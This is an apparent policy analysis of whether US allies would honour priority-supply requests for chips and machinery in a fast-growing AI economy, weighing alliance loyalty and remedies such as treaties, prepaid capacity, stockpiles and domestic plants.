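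Such growth might not last, since humanoid production started from almost nothing, and Binder expects economy-wide output to take several years to double at first. But the surge would first reach the plants that matter most. Binder also expects countries that control the machines to reinvest most of what they make to stay competitive. A partner with its own machine-tool plants would want to do the same, so its unmet need would rise along with the leader's demand.

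The partner would have to decide what an American promise is worth under these conditions. Suppose it estimates a 60 percent chance that the United States will give $5 billion of help in return for the use of half a memory plant, and no chance of that help if it refuses. The promise is then worth $3 billion, which more than covers the $1.4 billion gap. If the partner expects the United States to make all its own memory within two years, it might cut the estimate to 10 percent. The promise would then be worth $500 million, less than the gap, and the partner should refuse.

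Benson and Smith (2021) found a related problem between rivals in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*. States that want to form an alliance can avoid provoking a war by offering their common enemy concessions, but only if the alliance is limited in power or takes effect slowly enough. Their theory is about enemies, so it applies to partners only by analogy, but it suggests that an AI leader growing at a moderate pace could make bargains with its partners that one growing explosively could not.

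Partners have reason to expect AI to shift economic power heavily toward the United States. Forethought's default forecast is that middle powers "will be left in the dust," with the United States producing perhaps 99 percent of world output. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest, and describes the administration as preparing for "American AI dominance." A finance minister in Seoul or The Hague could reasonably ask whether their country would fall behind.

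Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a more encouraging account. No country can make advanced chips alone, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI systems might therefore direct workers in German factories to build robots, and most new manufacturing would be abroad. If several American AI companies competed for this work, the German owners might keep most of the profit. Partners' economies would then grow too, and the United States would have less need to request priority because factory owners would be eager to sell.

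The same essay describes how this could go wrong. The United States might reach about 70 percent of world output if its share grew as much as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution. It could then gradually cut itself off from other countries, accepting slower growth for a while in exchange for lasting dominance. A group of allies that outgrew authoritarian countries would also set a precedent that some members could later use against the others. A shared ideology or credible commitments might prevent this, according to the essay, which presents its conclusions as tentative.

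Neither Binder nor Forethought's discussion of trade between an AI leader and other countries mentions SOSAs or explains how a government would get a foreign factory to prioritize a particular order.

A request-by-request system could not keep up with demand on this scale. If the number of requests doubled every six months, an office that received 200 in the first half-year would receive 3,200 in the half-year two years later. Most would be for the same few products, so officials would in effect be dividing the output of whole industries one order at a time. Governments would need an agreed formula, such as a fixed share of each month's output for each country, with payment on delivery instead of promises.

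### Would allies stay loyal?

Optimists can point to how allies have behaved. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* reports that doubts about American reliability have grown under President Trump, but that core US allies have not hedged in response. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes a similar pattern in Pax Silica, an American-led framework for cooperation on semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and supply chains. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The EU joined in June 2026 after initial opposition from France.

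Allies also have few alternatives to American protection. If Japan refused an American request for chip materials and China then attacked, Japan would have weakened the only country able to defend it. And the United States may not need to ask for much. American customers already account for most of TSMC's revenue, so ordinary contracts would deliver most of the chips, and officials would have to request priority only for the rest.

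Skeptics can reply that a partner gives up almost nothing by signing a framework, but a lot by handing over half a plant. Brookings itself calls the US administration "highly transactional." Partners have also seen that the US can revoke access to American AI. Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its release. If the leader can withdraw its side of the exchange that quickly, a partner should demand compensation before it ships anything.

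Allies can also restrict supplies to put pressure on each other. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers, according to the Bennett School (2026). Both countries were American allies then and have since signed SOSAs. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, suggests that countries with little to gain from AI might try to slow it down, and calls controls on exports of ASML machinery an "appealing desperation move" even if they would not serve Dutch economic interests. Such controls would work best early, before the country leading in AI learned to make the machines itself.

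Governments may also be slow to build something better. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast very fast AI progress and called for a coalition of democracies to manage it. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 most of the technical forecasts examined had come true or were on track, but no coordinated coalition had formed.

The optimists have the better evidence about small requests and shared threats, where honoring a request takes little sacrifice. For large requests, their evidence shows only that allies still want to belong to American-led groups, and an ally could want that and still refuse to hand over most of a plant's output. The skeptics rely on forecasts of an economy that doesn't yet exist, but their main argument depends only on power shifting quickly, and the historical record on broken alliances supports that argument.

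### What would make supply more certain?

Each remedy changes a different part of the condition, or makes the partner's consent unnecessary:

| Remedy | Speed | Cost | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statutory basis for SOSAs | Months or years, because Congress must act | Low | Binds the US side only |
| Suspension after an improper refusal | Fast once the law exists | Low in money, but harms cooperation | Punishes a refusal but delivers nothing |
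| Binding treaties | Years | Low in money, high in political effort | Binds governments, with few remedies in a crisis |
| Prepaid capacity | Months | A fee every year, even without a crisis | Courts can enforce the contract, but an export ban could still stop delivery |
| Equity stakes | Months | High | Gives votes and information, but no automatic priority |
| Stockpiles | Immediate, if filled beforehand | High | Complete, if the stock is at home |
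| Plants in the United States | Years | Very high | Strong, because American law applies |

The Congressional Research Service proposed the first two. Its 2021 paper suggested a system of legal "pathways" for closer industrial integration, which could favor treaty allies such as NATO members, Japan and Australia over looser partners. That would make American help more predictable for those allies. Congress has taken a small step in this direction. The House Armed Services Committee's *Revitalizing the Defense Industrial Base Legislative Summary* lists a requirement for the Pentagon to maintain an initiative linking American defense firms with those of Indo-Pacific partners, though it covers general cooperation and not the delivery of particular orders.

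Threatening to suspend a partner's SOSA would give the United States limited leverage. Buyers in countries without a SOSA can also apply for American priority ratings, so a suspended partner might lose little unless Congress also barred its applications. The United States, meanwhile, would lose its agreed procedure for making requests in that country. Suspending the Netherlands during a chip shortage, for example, would undermine American efforts to obtain ASML machines.

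The United States could give partners more reason to believe it would return the favor by making room for allied orders in American plants. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Factsheet* describes a provision that would require the Pentagon to include foreign demand for American weapons when it plans industrial capacity.

A treaty could fix shares of output in advance. But partners would almost certainly insist on an exception for their own urgent needs, and the treaty would matter most when those needs arose. The parties to the European treaty of 2000 avoided this problem by promising only not to hinder deliveries.

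**Prepaid capacity** compensates displaced customers in advance. A buyer could pay the $1 billion memory plant $20 million a year for the right to claim 10 percent of its output at a month's notice. Until the buyer uses that right, the plant would sell those chips, worth $100 million a year, at a 15 percent discount to customers who accept the risk of delay. The discount costs the plant $15 million a year, so it earns an extra $5 million. In a crisis, the customers who have to wait would already have agreed to do so, and displacing them would cost close to nothing. Private AI companies could sign such contracts too, without having to show that their orders serve national defense.

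Neither a prepaid contract nor an equity stake can secure supply when the host government's own needs are unmet. The Dutch government showed the limits of ownership when it restricted the Chinese-owned Nexperia. Stakes are also expensive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would set rules for equity investments and raise the limit on unspent money in the act's fund from $750 million to $2 billion. Even $2 billion is only about 5 percent of what TSMC earns in a quarter.

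A government can draw on its own stockpiles in a crisis without anyone else's permission, but fast growth in demand would empty them quickly. If use of a material doubles every six months, a reserve that held six months' supply when the government filled it would last only about 11 days two years later. Stored AI processors would also lose value as better ones appeared. Spare parts for chipmaking machines are better to stockpile, because a few can keep a whole production line running.

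Plants on American soil offer the strongest legal control, although they would still depend on imported machines and materials. Unlike the other remedies, they also risk the partner's goodwill, because each new plant in Arizona makes the United States less dependent on Taiwan and so gives Taiwan less reason to expect American help in return for its chips. To keep that goodwill, a government could build some of the new capacity in the partner's country, under a contract that gives each side a fixed share of the output.
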